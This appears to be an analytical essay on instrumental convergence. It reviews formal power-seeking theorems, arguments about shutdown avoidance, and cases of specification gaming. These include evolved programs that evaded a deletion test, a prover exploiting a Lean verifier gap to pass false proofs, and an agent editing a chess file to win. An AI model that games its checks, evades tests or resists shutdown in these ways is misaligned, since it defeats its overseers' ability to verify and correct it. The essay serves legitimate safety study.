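Omohundro's argument starts from a robot whose goal is to win at chess, and REINS's reply starts from a program that can output only moves. Some researchers instead describe an environment, consider every goal an agent could have in it, and work out which actions serve most of those goals. Whether a subgoal is convergent then depends on which goals they count and on how the agent chooses a plan for its goal.

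Turner and colleagues developed the best-known version of this approach. They use Markov decision processes and represent a goal by a reward function, which assigns a reward to each state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and they study optimal policies, which collect as much reward as possible.

### Power as an average over goals

Turner and colleagues take power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money gives its owner power in this sense, and a person in handcuffs has little of it. They measure the power that a state *s* gives an agent as

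POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

Here R is a reward function drawn at random from a chosen distribution, and E is the average over those draws. V\*(*s*, γ) is the most reward an agent can collect starting from *s*. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, and a reward *t* steps later counts for γᵗ times its size. The formula subtracts R(*s*), the reward for the present state, because the agent cannot change that state. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

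If an agent can never leave a state, and the state gives a reward *r* at every step, then with γ = 0.9 the total is *r* + 0.9*r* + 0.81*r* + … = 10*r*. Subtracting the first *r* leaves 9*r*, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives *r*. If *r* is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, the POWER of the state is the average of *r*, which is 1/2.

Suppose the agent is at a fork where the left corridor leads to one room and the right corridor leads to three, and it can never leave a room once inside. Each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The left corridor has a POWER of 1/2, because the agent has to accept the single room's reward. The right corridor has a POWER of 3/4, because the agent can pick the best of three rooms, and the highest of *n* such draws averages *n*/(*n* + 1).

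An agent that maximizes its long-run average reward should head for the best of the four rooms. Each room is equally likely to be the best, so going right is optimal with probability 3/4. This equals the right corridor's POWER only because the left has a single room. With two rooms on the left, the left corridor's POWER would rise to 2/3 and the right corridor's would stay at 3/4, but the probability that going right is optimal would fall to 3/5.

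The agent's patience also matters. An agent with γ = 0 considers only the reward of the next state, and that state is a corridor whether it goes left or right. The two directions are therefore equally likely to be optimal, regardless of how many rooms are on either side.

### A vote among reward functions

These figures depend on the uniform distribution. If we were certain that only the left room gave reward, the left corridor would have more POWER than the right. Turner and colleagues therefore look for results that hold for most reward functions, and define "most" by rearranging rewards.

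Suppose the four rooms give rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1, which can be assigned to the rooms in 24 ways. The left room has the highest reward in six of these assignments, and one of the three rooms on the right has it in the other 18. Each assignment is a permutation of the original reward function, and the set of all 24 is called its orbit. Turner and colleagues compare the orbit to an electorate in which each reward function votes for the action that is optimal under it, so in this example going right wins by 18 votes to six.

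Going right never loses such a vote, whatever rewards we start with. If a reward function favours the left, we can make one that favours the right by swapping the rewards of the two corridors, and swapping the reward of the left room with that of one particular room on the right. Different reward functions that favour the left always produce different ones that favour the right, so at least as many favour the right as the left. Some reward functions may favour neither direction. For example, if three rooms give 1 and one gives 0, the orbit has four members. In the long run, one of them favours going right and the other three make both directions equally good.

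The vote gives every permutation the same weight, but Turner and colleagues point out in a footnote that people may in practice be more likely to specify some members of an orbit than others.

### The theorems and Pac-Man

Three of their results extend this reasoning to larger environments.

Proposition 6.9 compares two actions, *a* and *b*. Suppose that swapping some pairs of states turns every course open to the agent after *b* into a course open to it after *a*. Then, at every discount rate, *a* leads to at least as much POWER as *b* for most distributions of rewards, and *a* is at least as likely to be optimal for most of them. The POWER result requires that *b* cannot lead back to the present state, and the optimality result requires that the agent can reach the states beyond *a* and *b* only through those actions. The fork meets both conditions. Turner and colleagues also apply the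 idea to a robot that would lose options by breaking a vase in its room.

Few real environments have such exact symmetry. Theorem 6.13 requires less of it, but covers only agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future. For these agents, all that matters is the final destination, either a single state or a pattern of states that the agent keeps revisiting. If one set of destinations contains a copy of another, and the remaining destinations share no states with either, then under most reward functions the agent is at least as likely to do best by ending up in the larger set as in the smaller one.

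Corollary 6.14 applies this to an agent that can stay forever in any of at least three states. For each of those states, most reward functions favour ending up somewhere else. Modellers often represent shutdown as a state that the agent cannot leave, so most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown when the agent has at least two other states in which it can stay forever.

The video game Pac-Man illustrates the corollary. The example keeps the game's maze, ghosts and rules of movement but removes the score. If the player goes left, a ghost will catch them and the game will end on a "game over" screen that never changes. By going right, the player can still reach thousands of long-run outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour going right, although few of them resemble the game's real score.

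The corollary is about where agents end up, so it does not rule out passing through a state, as when a robot pauses in the middle of a room on its way somewhere else. Gaining POWER is also not always optimal. In one small environment that Turner and colleagues construct, going north leads to a POWER of 3/4 and going northeast to 2/3. But when rewards are independent and uniform, going northeast is optimal with probability 2/3 and going north with probability 1/3. The northern state gives access to more destinations, but it is a detour for most reward functions.

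### What the modeller puts in the environment

The rooms at the fork could equally be final positions in a chess game. Suppose one move forces the game into a single final position, while another leaves three within reach. More reward functions favour the second move. The model contains only positions, so this preference does not involve survival or computing power. The convergence is in-domain and resembles the preference for mobility in early game-playing programs.

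A modeller can add an off-switch to this game as one extra state. Before the program moves, it can either let its operator turn it off for good or play on and reach any of the four final positions. If the rewards are independent and uniform, being off is the best of the five outcomes with probability 1/5, so playing on is optimal with probability 4/5. The same theorem applies, but the convergence is now out-of-domain because of the added state.

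Turner and colleagues make no claim about which environment a real system is in. They conjecture, but do not prove, that very patient optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. To apply their theorems to a server room, someone has to include it in the model and show that it has the required symmetry.

### A reward that depends only on the board

Another difficulty in applying these theorems to chess is that a chess reward depends only on the board, so it is unusual among its own permutations once the model includes anything else. This is an inference from the definitions, and Turner and colleagues do not draw it.

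After a chess game ends, the computer can be switched off, sit idle, sort files or copy the program to another machine, and it then stays in that condition. Each of these four conditions can follow a win or a loss, so the model has eight end states. The chess reward is 1 for the four states with a win and 0 for the four with a loss.

There are 70 ways to distribute four 1s and four 0s over eight states. The reward depends on the board alone in only two of them, the original and the version that rewards losing. In the other 68, the reward depends on something outside the game. For example, one might give 1 for a win followed by copying and 0 for a win followed by sitting idle.

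From the finished win, the program can reach only the four states that include a win. The orbit then votes as follows:

| Which choice gives more reward? | Number of permutations |
|---|---|
| Staying on | 34 |
| Being switched off | 4 |
| Neither | 32 |

Most reward functions here favour staying on, by a large margin, but the chess reward favours neither option. The game is over, so a program rewarded only for the result has no reason to prefer one state of the computer to another. It would therefore be wrong to infer from the majority that the reward function the designers actually wrote favours staying on.

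A board-only reward can still favour staying on in other situations, such as midway through a game the program could still win. But we learn this by working out the best plan for that reward, as Omohundro did for the chess robot, and the vote doesn't help with that calculation.

Turner and colleagues stress that their results also hold for individual reward functions, so they don't require uncertainty about the goal. This is correct, but for an individual reward function the result is about most of its permutations. They also acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, which a plain count leaves out.

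A trained system may not end up with the goal its designers wrote. Thorstad recounts an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. The agent came to value the keys as well, and when there were plenty of them it collected keys and ignored the chests, so training can turn an instrumental subgoal into a final goal. But keys are part of the game, so the mistaken goal still lay within the domain. If training gave a chess program a goal that also concerned the state of the computer, the vote above would be more relevant, although nothing in the training process makes all 70 versions equally likely.

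### Agents that are not optimal

Real agents rarely find optimal policies, and this affects how much power they have. Turner and colleagues note that some policy would have you choose the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to conclude that you have the power to win the lottery. In an appendix, they therefore give a second version of POWER, which averages what an agent would achieve with the best policy it knows.

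In their example, going left leads to two end states that are easy to find. Going right leads to one that is easy to find and two more that each require finding a single action out of 10^(10^10). If rewards are uniform and the agent cares about the long run, a perfect agent has a POWER of 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. An agent that will never find the two hidden actions still has 2/3 on the left but only 1/2 on the right, so going right gives it less power even though more end states exist there.

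A chess player who has a forced win but cannot find it is in the same situation. By the second measure, whatever helps the player find the win increases its power, even though the legal moves stay the same. Computing power therefore has a value it did not have for the perfect reasoner in the resource model.

In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the main theorems from optimal agents to decision-making procedures they call parametrically retargetable. Roughly, this means that changing some parameter, such as the reward function, can redirect the procedure from one outcome to another. Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes this work and adds that useful training processes for AI are often retargetable. It also gives lower bounds on the tendency to seek power. A larger share of the parameter settings lead to power-seeking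 when more power is at stake.

Suppose an agent at the fork accepts any reward of at least 0.5 and picks at random among the rooms that meet this standard. If the rewards are 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, then in half of the 24 permutations one good room is on each side, and the agent is equally likely to go left or right. In the other half, both good rooms are on the right, so it always goes right. The agent isn't optimal, because it often settles for 0.6, but it still goes right more often overall.

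Suppose a program always takes the first option on its list. Changing its reward function does not change its behaviour, so it cannot be retargeted that way. If the first option is the left corridor, it will go left however its rewards are permuted. A program that searches only over chess moves is partly retargetable. New rewards can change which move it chooses, but no reward function can make it rent a server.

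Turner predicted in the dissertation that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. This prediction is about what would best serve those objectives. It does not address whether an actual AI would choose such a plan, which Turner later wrote about at more length.

### Whether the danger lies in the plans themselves

Some people who worry about AI think the range of goals hardly matters. Rob Bensinger argued in 2023 that the danger comes from difficult tasks themselves. He considers a plan picked at random, with a weighting based on length, from all the plans that would achieve some enormously ambitious technological goal. He expects that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone, even though nobody chose it out of malice.

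Turner replied that Bensinger's argument is for a different thesis from instrumental convergence. Instrumental convergence is a claim about most goals, whereas Bensinger's argument is about most plans that succeed at one hard goal, which Turner calls success-conditioned convergence. Both theses need an assumption about how the AI selects its plans. One such assumption is that it picks successful plans at random, weighted by length, but an AI averse to lying would select different plans.

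The world does limit which choices are possible. Turner gives the example of a hallway with a one-way door at each end, one leading to apples and the other to bananas. Nobody in the hallway can eat both fruits within the next minute, whatever they want and however cleverly they plan. But the hallway doesn't determine which door a person will choose.

The same distinction applies to a computer-using agent that has to beat a much stronger chess engine. Suppose editing the file that stores the position would work 95% of the time and honest play 30% of the time. The difference between these success rates is a fact about the task. An agent that picks the plan most likely to succeed edits the file. An agent that first discards every plan that breaks the rules plays honestly and usually loses. A move searcher never considers editing the file, because it compares only moves. The three systems have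 the same goal and task but differ in how they generate and choose plans.

Turner accepts that a weaker claim might be true. If developers train an AI very hard for success, and most of the plans that would succeed are unsafe, the AI might by default learn to choose unsafe ones. Researchers would have to study training to establish this. Turner also says the argument does not show that advanced AI is safe.

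### Three strengths of convergence

Tarsney uses a more general model than Turner and colleagues. The agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events, and its utility depends on the final outcome. Its choices determine a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome, such as 50% for a win, 30% for a draw and 20% for a loss. A position gives the agent more power if it lets the agent choose from a wider range of lotteries.

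Tarsney represents ignorance about goals with a random agent that maximizes expected utility. We have no reason in advance to think it prefers any particular outcome, and we cannot rule out any pattern of preferences except indifference between all outcomes, which has probability zero. Convergence is weak if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the less powerful one, strict if it is more likely to choose the more powerful one, and absolute if it does so with probability 1.

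How strong the convergence is depends on what "a wider range" means:

| What the more powerful position offers | Strongest convergence that holds |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other position offers, and at least one more | Strict |
| Every lottery the other position offers, with room to adjust each one in any direction | Absolute |
| The same as the first row, but only after some outcomes swap labels | Weak |
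| The same as the second row, but only after some outcomes swap labels | Strict |

The second row fits a very useful resource. Suppose a player has a 50% chance of a win, 30% of a draw and 20% of a loss, and a faster processor would let the player shift up to five percentage points from any result to any other. Players who wanted to win, draw or even lose would all choose the processor if it were free or its cost were small enough. Players with different goals would therefore converge on something outside the board. Tarsney cautions that it is a considerable idealization to suppose that money or computing power helps with every possible end.

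Tarsney gets a similar result for survival. A destroyed agent can't affect anything, so it has only one lottery over outcomes available. A surviving agent has at least as many to choose from if it could produce that same lottery by doing nothing. Free information also never narrows an agent's choice, since the agent can ignore it. This point about information is close to a theorem by I. J. Good, the statistician who discussed Slater's chess paper with Turing.

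Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. If power is the ability to pursue your ends at no cost, it is trivially useful, as free birthday candles are. Tarsney grants that the first two results are elementary but replies that they have nontrivial consequences, including the agent's willingness to take risks for a more powerful position. The more serious limitation is that real choices nearly always close off some possibilities, so the first two rows rarely describe them exactly.

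### Positions that power cannot rank

Often, neither of two positions gives more power than the other. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions could predict the choices of every kind of random agent. A version of the proof with three outcomes applies to a chess tournament.

A game has three possible results, and a player can continue it in one of two ways. The cautious way lets the player rule out one result, leaving the other two with a probability of 1/2 each. The ambitious way lets the player raise the probability of one result to 3/5, leaving the other two at 1/5 each.

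If a draw is enough to win the tournament, the player values a win or a draw at 1 and a loss at 0. The cautious way rules out a loss and is worth 1, while the ambitious way is worth at most 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5. If the player needs a win, the cautious way is worth 1/2 and the ambitious way 3/5. So a player who needs only a draw chooses the cautious way, and one who needs a win chooses the ambitious way. We can't tell from the definition of a random agent which kind of player is more common, so we can't predict what either will do just from knowing that both want power.

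The difficulty largely disappears as an agent's power becomes nearly absolute. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty, so no other position could serve its goals better. An agent with nearly absolute power would be in almost as good a position. Tarsney concludes that convergence is more useful for predicting agents that have a good chance of gaining this much power than for predicting agents in a world of many competitors, where seeking power is risky and closes off other things they might want.

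A perfect chess player in a winning position has something like absolute power over the result, so a second processor did not help it. A player that wants to win every future game against every opponent is much further from having that kind of power over its results.

### Desires chosen at random

Gallow also supposes that an agent's desires are random, but derives fewer of the subgoals on Bostrom's list. For Gallow, a means is convergent if an agent choosing among *n* options is more than 1/*n* likely to choose it. This is a low bar, since the agent may still be unlikely to choose it. Gallow finds three tendencies.

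The first tendency is towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose an agent has three options, two with certain results and one that gives either of two other results with equal probability. If the desirability of each result is an independent draw from the same normal distribution, the agent will choose each certain option with a probability of about 35% and the gamble with a probability of about 30%. The gamble is less likely to be chosen because it averages two draws, which makes it less likely to be very good, and an option usually has to be very good to come first. Learning to think better may leave more to chance, because the agent cannot predict what it will choose afterwards. So this tendency does not clearly support the idea that agents will improve their own minds.

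The second tendency is to keep one's present desires. An agent whose desires change may later choose something that it now ranks lower. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), however, argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals.

The third bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. In one game, the agent can either take the day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next day's prize. If there are ten prizes and the agent's desires are random, the probability that the first prize is the best is 1/10, so the probability that the agent should wait on the first day is 9/10. This game has the same structure as the earlier fork, with nine rooms on the right.

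An agent with random desires won't necessarily try to stay alive, because it prefers acts that may lead to more choices, even if they may also kill it. Gallow describes a game in which the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Most plans in this game begin with pulling the trigger, because no choices follow the safe option. Other things being equal, the agent is therefore much more likely to play than to take the safe option.

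Tarsney and Gallow reach different conclusions about survival partly because they count outcomes differently. In Tarsney's argument, an agent that survives can get the same lottery as a destroyed agent by doing nothing. Gallow mostly considers "grand-world" decisions, where an outcome's description includes what the agent did to bring it about. Being destroyed and surviving without doing anything are then different outcomes, so no option includes everything another offers, and a random agent could prefer either.

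Gallow thinks that real agents face grand-world decisions. An AI that wants to calculate the digits of π might not want to stop calculating to turn people into computers. But a chess reward that depends only on the board ignores such differences, so a program with that reward may be indifferent where an agent with random grand-world desires would almost always have a preference.

Convergence arguments rely on the claim that resources would promote an agent's goals. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that these arguments need an account of what promoting a goal is. On one existing kind of account, an act promotes a goal by making it more likely to be achieved. Sharadin argues that neither this kind of account nor a rival based on fit supports dangerous convergence.

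### What the theorems leave unproved

In a 2026 paper, Thorstad asks whether such theorems could support the claim that many intelligent agents will seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity, and raises three objections to Turner and colleagues' version.

According to the first, the theorems address a different premise, because they are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. An agent that already wanted to disempower people would have reason to avoid shutdown, but avoiding shutdown does not require disempowering anyone. An agent with more POWER is better placed to achieve its goals, whether it wants to conquer the world, drink green tea or save the whales. This is right about the theorems, but resisting shutdown would already be a subgoal outside the domain, as would taking a single processor.

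The second objection is that designers could easily remove the supposed threat. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large group of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave them. In the off-switch example, being off was the best of five outcomes with probability 1/5. If 20 dream states replace the off state, the best of the 24 outcomes is in Dreamland with probability 20/24, or 5/6, so under the theorems the agent would tend to retire there.

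A natural reply is that an intelligent agent would see that the dream states are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad sympathizes with this reply but points out that if similar states count as one, the original argument against shutdown can no longer rely on the number of states. A defender could plausibly say that the states of a running computer differ in ways that matter for many goals, while ways of counting sheep do not. But this defense assumes something about what agents are likely to want, which the vote was supposed to avoid.

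The third objection concerns permutations. Suppose someone helps an old lady across the street, valuing that at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those two values swapped would rob her. We can't infer from the existence of this permutation what the helpful person will do, or that the person was lucky to turn out helpful. If we add blackmail and murder to the options, most permutations favour a crime, but the person is no more dangerous than before. Thorstad thinks the same is true of an AI that has learned reasonably good values from reasonably good training.

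Turner and colleagues would accept part of this, since they say their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. They recommend the count for cases where we have no other information about the reward. They could also appeal to retargetability, which connects the permutations to changes developers can make. If changing the reward can redirect a training process to many different outcomes, then a mistake in the reward may redirect it too. The theorems do not address how often developers make such mistakes in training, or in which direction.

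Tarsney adds that exact probabilities may matter little when the stakes are high, since even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be alarming. But Tarsney also says the goals of real AI systems may be nothing like random ones, and AlphaZero's reward for winning games is a clear example.

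## Whether a fixed list of moves limits what the moves can do

A program that can output only moves can still affect things outside the game, contrary to what the search-space argument assumes, because a move is a physical event as well as a symbol in the rules. When a chess engine sends "e2e4", it uses electricity, and another program has to read those four characters, store them and redraw the board. A fixed list of moves determines what a program can send, but what happens next depends on who or what receives it.

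### A tic-tac-toe move that used up memory

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of evolved programs that surprised the people running them. In one account, students in a 1997 graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a contest of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. Most of the programs searched ahead for good moves, but one was a neural network produced by an evolutionary algorithm, which makes varied copies of the versions that score best. The network took the board as input and gave a square as output, encoded in a way that allowed enormous coordinates.

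This player won many games by immediately moving to a square extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include the new square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the game. Storing one byte per square of a million-by-million board takes a terabyte, far more memory than an ordinary computer had in 1997.

The player's only goal was to win, and it could only output squares on the board, yet it crashed other programs. This worked because it had a very long list of squares to choose from. The trick would have failed if the designers had allowed only moves within ten squares of an existing mark.

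### An oscillator that turned out to be a radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a search with a finite list of outputs. The search was meant to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose voltage rises and falls at a steady rate, here 25,000 times a second. An evolutionary algorithm chose the settings for a grid of switches that connected ten transistors. A computer then set the physical switches, measured the circuit's output 20 times over two milliseconds and scored it. Oscillation hardly ever arises by chance in such a network, so Layzell also rewarded strong output, even if it was only noise, to give the search somewhere to start.

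Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency. Some other high-scoring circuits did not oscillate stably. They seem to have picked up and amplified radio signals from nearby computers, which were steady enough over two milliseconds to earn a good score. Metal tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial.

Some of the real oscillators also depended on nearby equipment and stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a neighboring workbench. In earlier experiments, circuits had worked only while the oscilloscope measuring them was connected.

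In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Bob worries that a brilliant prover might find a use for the radio waves its circuits give off. Here, a blind search over switch settings found circuits that used radio waves from other computers, but the circuits did not affect those computers.

Bird and Layzell argue that a simulated circuit could not have found these signals, because an experimenter would first have had to write them into the simulation. This supports the idea that a program trained on simulated chess games will stay within chess. But a simulation confines a search to whatever its code does, including mistakes its designers did not intend. Lehman and colleagues describe simulated swimming creatures that evolved to twitch small body parts very fast, exploiting errors in the simulated physics to move at impossible speeds.

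### Proofs that never reached the kernel

Theorem provers provide more recent cases. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write proofs in Lean, with a reward of 1 for each proof that Lean verified and 0 otherwise. The larger model, with 671 billion parameters, solved 49 of 658 problems from PutnamBench, a collection based on a North American university competition. The smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, solved 13 problems that the larger one had not. Ren and colleagues called this unexpected. They noticed that the smaller model often used a particular technique on problems about the sizes of finite sets, and presented it as a skill discovered through reinforcement learning.

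Some of these solutions were not valid proofs. Wang Jingting pointed this out the day after the results appeared, in *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, a forum thread started by Jiang (2025). Both of the small model's example proofs in the paper relied on a command that helps people search Lean's library while they work. The command can leave a gap in a proof. Lean normally reports such gaps, but Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, explains that in some circumstances the version DeepSeek used gave no warning and never sent the proof to the kernel for checking. People had by then found at least three such proofs, two of them for PutnamBench problems. *LeanTree* (2025) suggests that the flaw may explain why the small model beat the large one on some problems.

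*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) later counted how often the small model's accepted proofs depended on a hidden gap. The study used 659 PutnamBench problems and an old version of Lean that still had the flaw. It compared plain sampling, where the model makes many attempts, with a tree search that uses the results of Lean's checks to choose which proof plans to develop.

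| Method | Attempts per problem | Problems solved according to Lean | Problems left after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Plain sampling | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

With plain sampling, making four times as many attempts added five apparent solutions, but only one passed the audit. Tree search produced more solutions than plain sampling, both false and valid. At 128 attempts, the share of false solutions was almost the same for both methods, at 43% and 44%. Vamshi and Yang suggest that search could increase the number of false proofs when a model already tends to produce them, but they do not attribute the false proofs to the search itself.

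The same audit found no such proofs from two other provers. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) concludes from the DeepSeek case that provers trained by reinforcement learning will find and exploit any loophole that increases their reward. The evidence that they will exploit every such loophole is thin. The other two provers may never have come across this flaw in training, or may not have been rewarded for using it.

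### Selection without representation

These exploits arose because they scored well, and no part of the system had to represent why they worked. Suppose one tic-tac-toe player in 1,000 opens with distant moves and wins 90% of its games, while the others win 50%. If players leave copies in proportion to their wins, the ratio of distant movers to the rest grows by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 in each generation. After 12 generations the distant movers outnumber the rest, because 1.8¹² is about 1,157. This calculation depends only on the number of wins, whatever their cause. The real network received only the board as input, so it had no information about its opponents' memory.

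Reinforcement learning can work in a similar way. In each round of training, Ren and colleagues' model made 32 attempts at each of 256 problems, or 8,192 in total. If each attempt had a one in 10,000 chance of exploiting a flaw, at least one would do so in about 56% of rounds. The training method then compared each attempt's reward with those of the other attempts at the same problem. If a false proof was the only one that Lean accepted, its reward was 1 and the average was 1/32. If Lean also accepted 15 valid proofs, the average rose to 1/2, so the false proof's reward was much closer to it. This kind of training therefore reinforces a false proof most strongly on problems where the model has few valid ones.

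In Rute's thread, a commenter remarks that the model is outputting correct proofs by the standard it was trained on. Both kinds of accepted proof earn the same reward, so training doesn't teach the model to distinguish them. Rute also suggests that the model may have treated the flawed step as legitimate reasoning, though nobody in the discussion had seen its reasoning on those problems. The 13 extra solutions came from a mode that writes a proof without reasoning first, so they give little evidence either way. Unlike a circuit of ten transistors, which cannot represent a computer across the room, a language model might represent something about Lean's weaknesses.

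Gram Stone's point about ontology therefore applies only to planned effects, since selection can favour an effect that the program cannot represent. This can happen only if some version of the program produces the effect by chance and the effect improves that version's score during selection. A handwritten engine that nobody trains or selects does not meet the second condition.

The improvement also has to give the version that caused it an advantage over the others. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment that evolved computer programs and scored them by comparing their output with correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, and the scoring software then gave every program perfect marks, so selection did not favour the one that had deleted them. Similarly, if one version of a chess program somehow obtained a faster processor that every version shared, selection would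 not favour that version.

### One exploit for one task

None of these systems showed a general tendency to gather resources. The tic-tac-toe player used up its opponents' memory without gaining any itself. The circuits used radio signals that happened to be present, and the DeepSeek model got proofs accepted but gained no computing power. In another experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe, researchers limited how much processor time evolved programs could use, and some evolved to sleep forever because sleeping did not count towards the limit.

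A convergent subgoal should help in many situations. A faster processor, for example, could help with tic-tac-toe, competition mathematics and physics. But these exploits stopped working after small changes. In tic-tac-toe, a distant move achieves nothing against a program that doesn't store the empty squares. Vamshi and Yang found that the DeepSeek model's false proofs never succeeded on two collections of physics problems. They suggest the model did not know enough about formal physics to write the surrounding proof.

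Selection has trouble finding plans whose early steps bring no benefit. Suppose that getting a second processor takes three unusual outputs in a row, each with a probability of one in 1,000, and that the score improves only after the third. The whole sequence has a probability of one in a billion, so at 8,192 attempts per round it would appear about once in 122,000 rounds. A system that understood what the three steps were for could carry them out deliberately. Selection would also find them much sooner if each step improved the score a little, so the calculation does not rule out evolved resource-gathering, but it helps explain why the known exploits are so simple.

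The case closest to one of Bostrom's convergent subgoals involves survival. Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves, from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system tested each mutant separately and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway, because the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received the inputs used in the test. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. The organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their copying, so some of them passed the test and copied faster afterwards.

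These organisms avoided deletion without any concept of it. But the system selected for survival and copying, so avoiding deletion was closer to a final goal than to a subgoal.

### Tighter checks on proofs

Lean's developers fixed the flaw behind the false DeepSeek proofs, but it remained for researchers who kept using an older version for consistency. Rute recommended several checks in addition to Lean's ordinary verdict, such as listing the axioms that a finished theorem depends on. In the DeepSeek case, this would have shown that the theorem did not exist. *LeanTree* bans the search command by default. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend putting the strictest checks into the training reward, so that false proofs earn no reward from the start.

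Comparator, a tool for checking Lean proofs, accepts only a conservative set of axioms and forbids some risky commands. It is useful because a Lean file can contain both proofs and programs that run while Lean checks the file. Lean's release notes of 22 July 2026 describe a flaw in the kernel that Patrick Hulin found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting the flaw required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, so proofs checked with comparator were safe from it.

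The Lean notes of 28 July 2026 report a more serious kernel flaw, found by Ramana Kumar, that could get a false proof past comparator as well. Nanoda, an independently written checker, did not have this flaw, but it had recently had an unrelated one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. Lean's developers fixed the kernel, advised users to update nanoda too, and promised to invest in more independent checkers. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reported another flaw, outside the kernel, which the security company had found while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

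People found the 2026 flaws by reviewing the software or looking for weaknesses, sometimes with AI tools. The flaws show that there were exploits for a prover to stumble on in training, though these were not found that way.

With Alice's one-bit prover, a person receives only one bit, but the verifier first has to read a complete and possibly very long proof. If the verifier has a flaw, the prover might be able to get a 1 for a false proof, and the person who receives the 1 cannot tell. Several independent checkers make this harder, because one proof has to get past all of them.

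### The people who read the output

People may act on what a system produces even when the software works perfectly. In the DeepSeek case, people contributed to both the failure and its discovery. Ren and colleagues examined the small model's proofs and reported the pattern in them as a skill, which raised their total on PutnamBench from 49 to 62. Other readers noticed the problem within a day, partly because one proof barely used the theorem's assumptions. In the same discussion, one participant reran all the published solutions to another set of problems and reported no issues, but minutes later someone else pointed to an incomplete proof among them. Rute later called meticulous human review the best safeguard, since the false proofs had passed several standard automatic checks.

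This safeguard may weaken as false proofs become harder to recognize. Kumar demonstrated the July flaw with a supposed proof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. According to *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, a post on LessWrong, anyone who reviewed the proof, including the AI model Claude, could see that it was a cheat. The post's author bets that within a year a false proof of this kind will go undetected by both people and AI.

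How much a system can convey to its readers depends partly on how many outputs it can choose from. The table also gives this number in bits.

| Output | Possible outputs | Bits | What the receiver normally does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A verdict on one theorem | 2 | 1 | Relies on the theorem or does not |
| One square on a board extending a million squares in each direction | About 4 × 10¹² | 42 | Adds a mark to the board |
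| 40 chess moves, each from 30 legal ones | About 10⁵⁹ | 196 | Plays the moves |
| 100 tokens, each from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰ | 1,661 | Reads a claim, follows a request or runs a command |

A single distant tic-tac-toe move carries more information than eight chess moves. But the opposing programs crashed because of how they stored the board, and a program that rejected distant squares would have handled the same move safely. Even one bit could set off an alarm, so the number of bits limits how many different messages a system can send but not what any one of them can do.

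A short list still has a practical advantage, because engineers can test how the receiving software responds to each item.

Chess moves are also a poor way to influence a reader. At five bits per letter, 40 freely chosen moves could spell out a 39-letter message to a reader who knew the code. But a program trying to win can't choose so freely. If it had two equally good moves on every turn, it could choose between them without weakening its play, and 40 such choices would carry 40 bits, or eight letters.

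A system that writes free text can output a request for a second processor, with reasons. Its operator can understand the request without any code to interpret it, and can act on it even if the system itself has no access to hardware.

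## Whether outside resources would raise the score, and whether the system can find out

A system that can ask its operator for a second processor has a reason to ask only if the processor would improve its results. Even then, it won't ask unless it, or the process that trained it, registers the improvement. Chess programmers and theorem-proving researchers have measured how much extra computing power improves results, but they have written much less about whether the systems can detect the improvement themselves.

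### What more time is worth to a chess engine

Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% against them, and a player rated 10 points above should score about 51%.

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) compares chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and finds that ten times as much computing power goes with 242 more points, or about 73 points per doubling. Later programs also had better software, so the hardware may not explain all of this. But a direct test reported in *Useful data*, a page from the wiki of the chess engine Stockfish, gave the same figure. A copy of the engine with eight times as much thinking time as another won 561 games out of 1,000 and lost 5, a lead of 218 points, or 73 per doubling. Running the engine on eight processor threads instead of one gave 179 points, so extra threads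 helped nearly as much as extra time.

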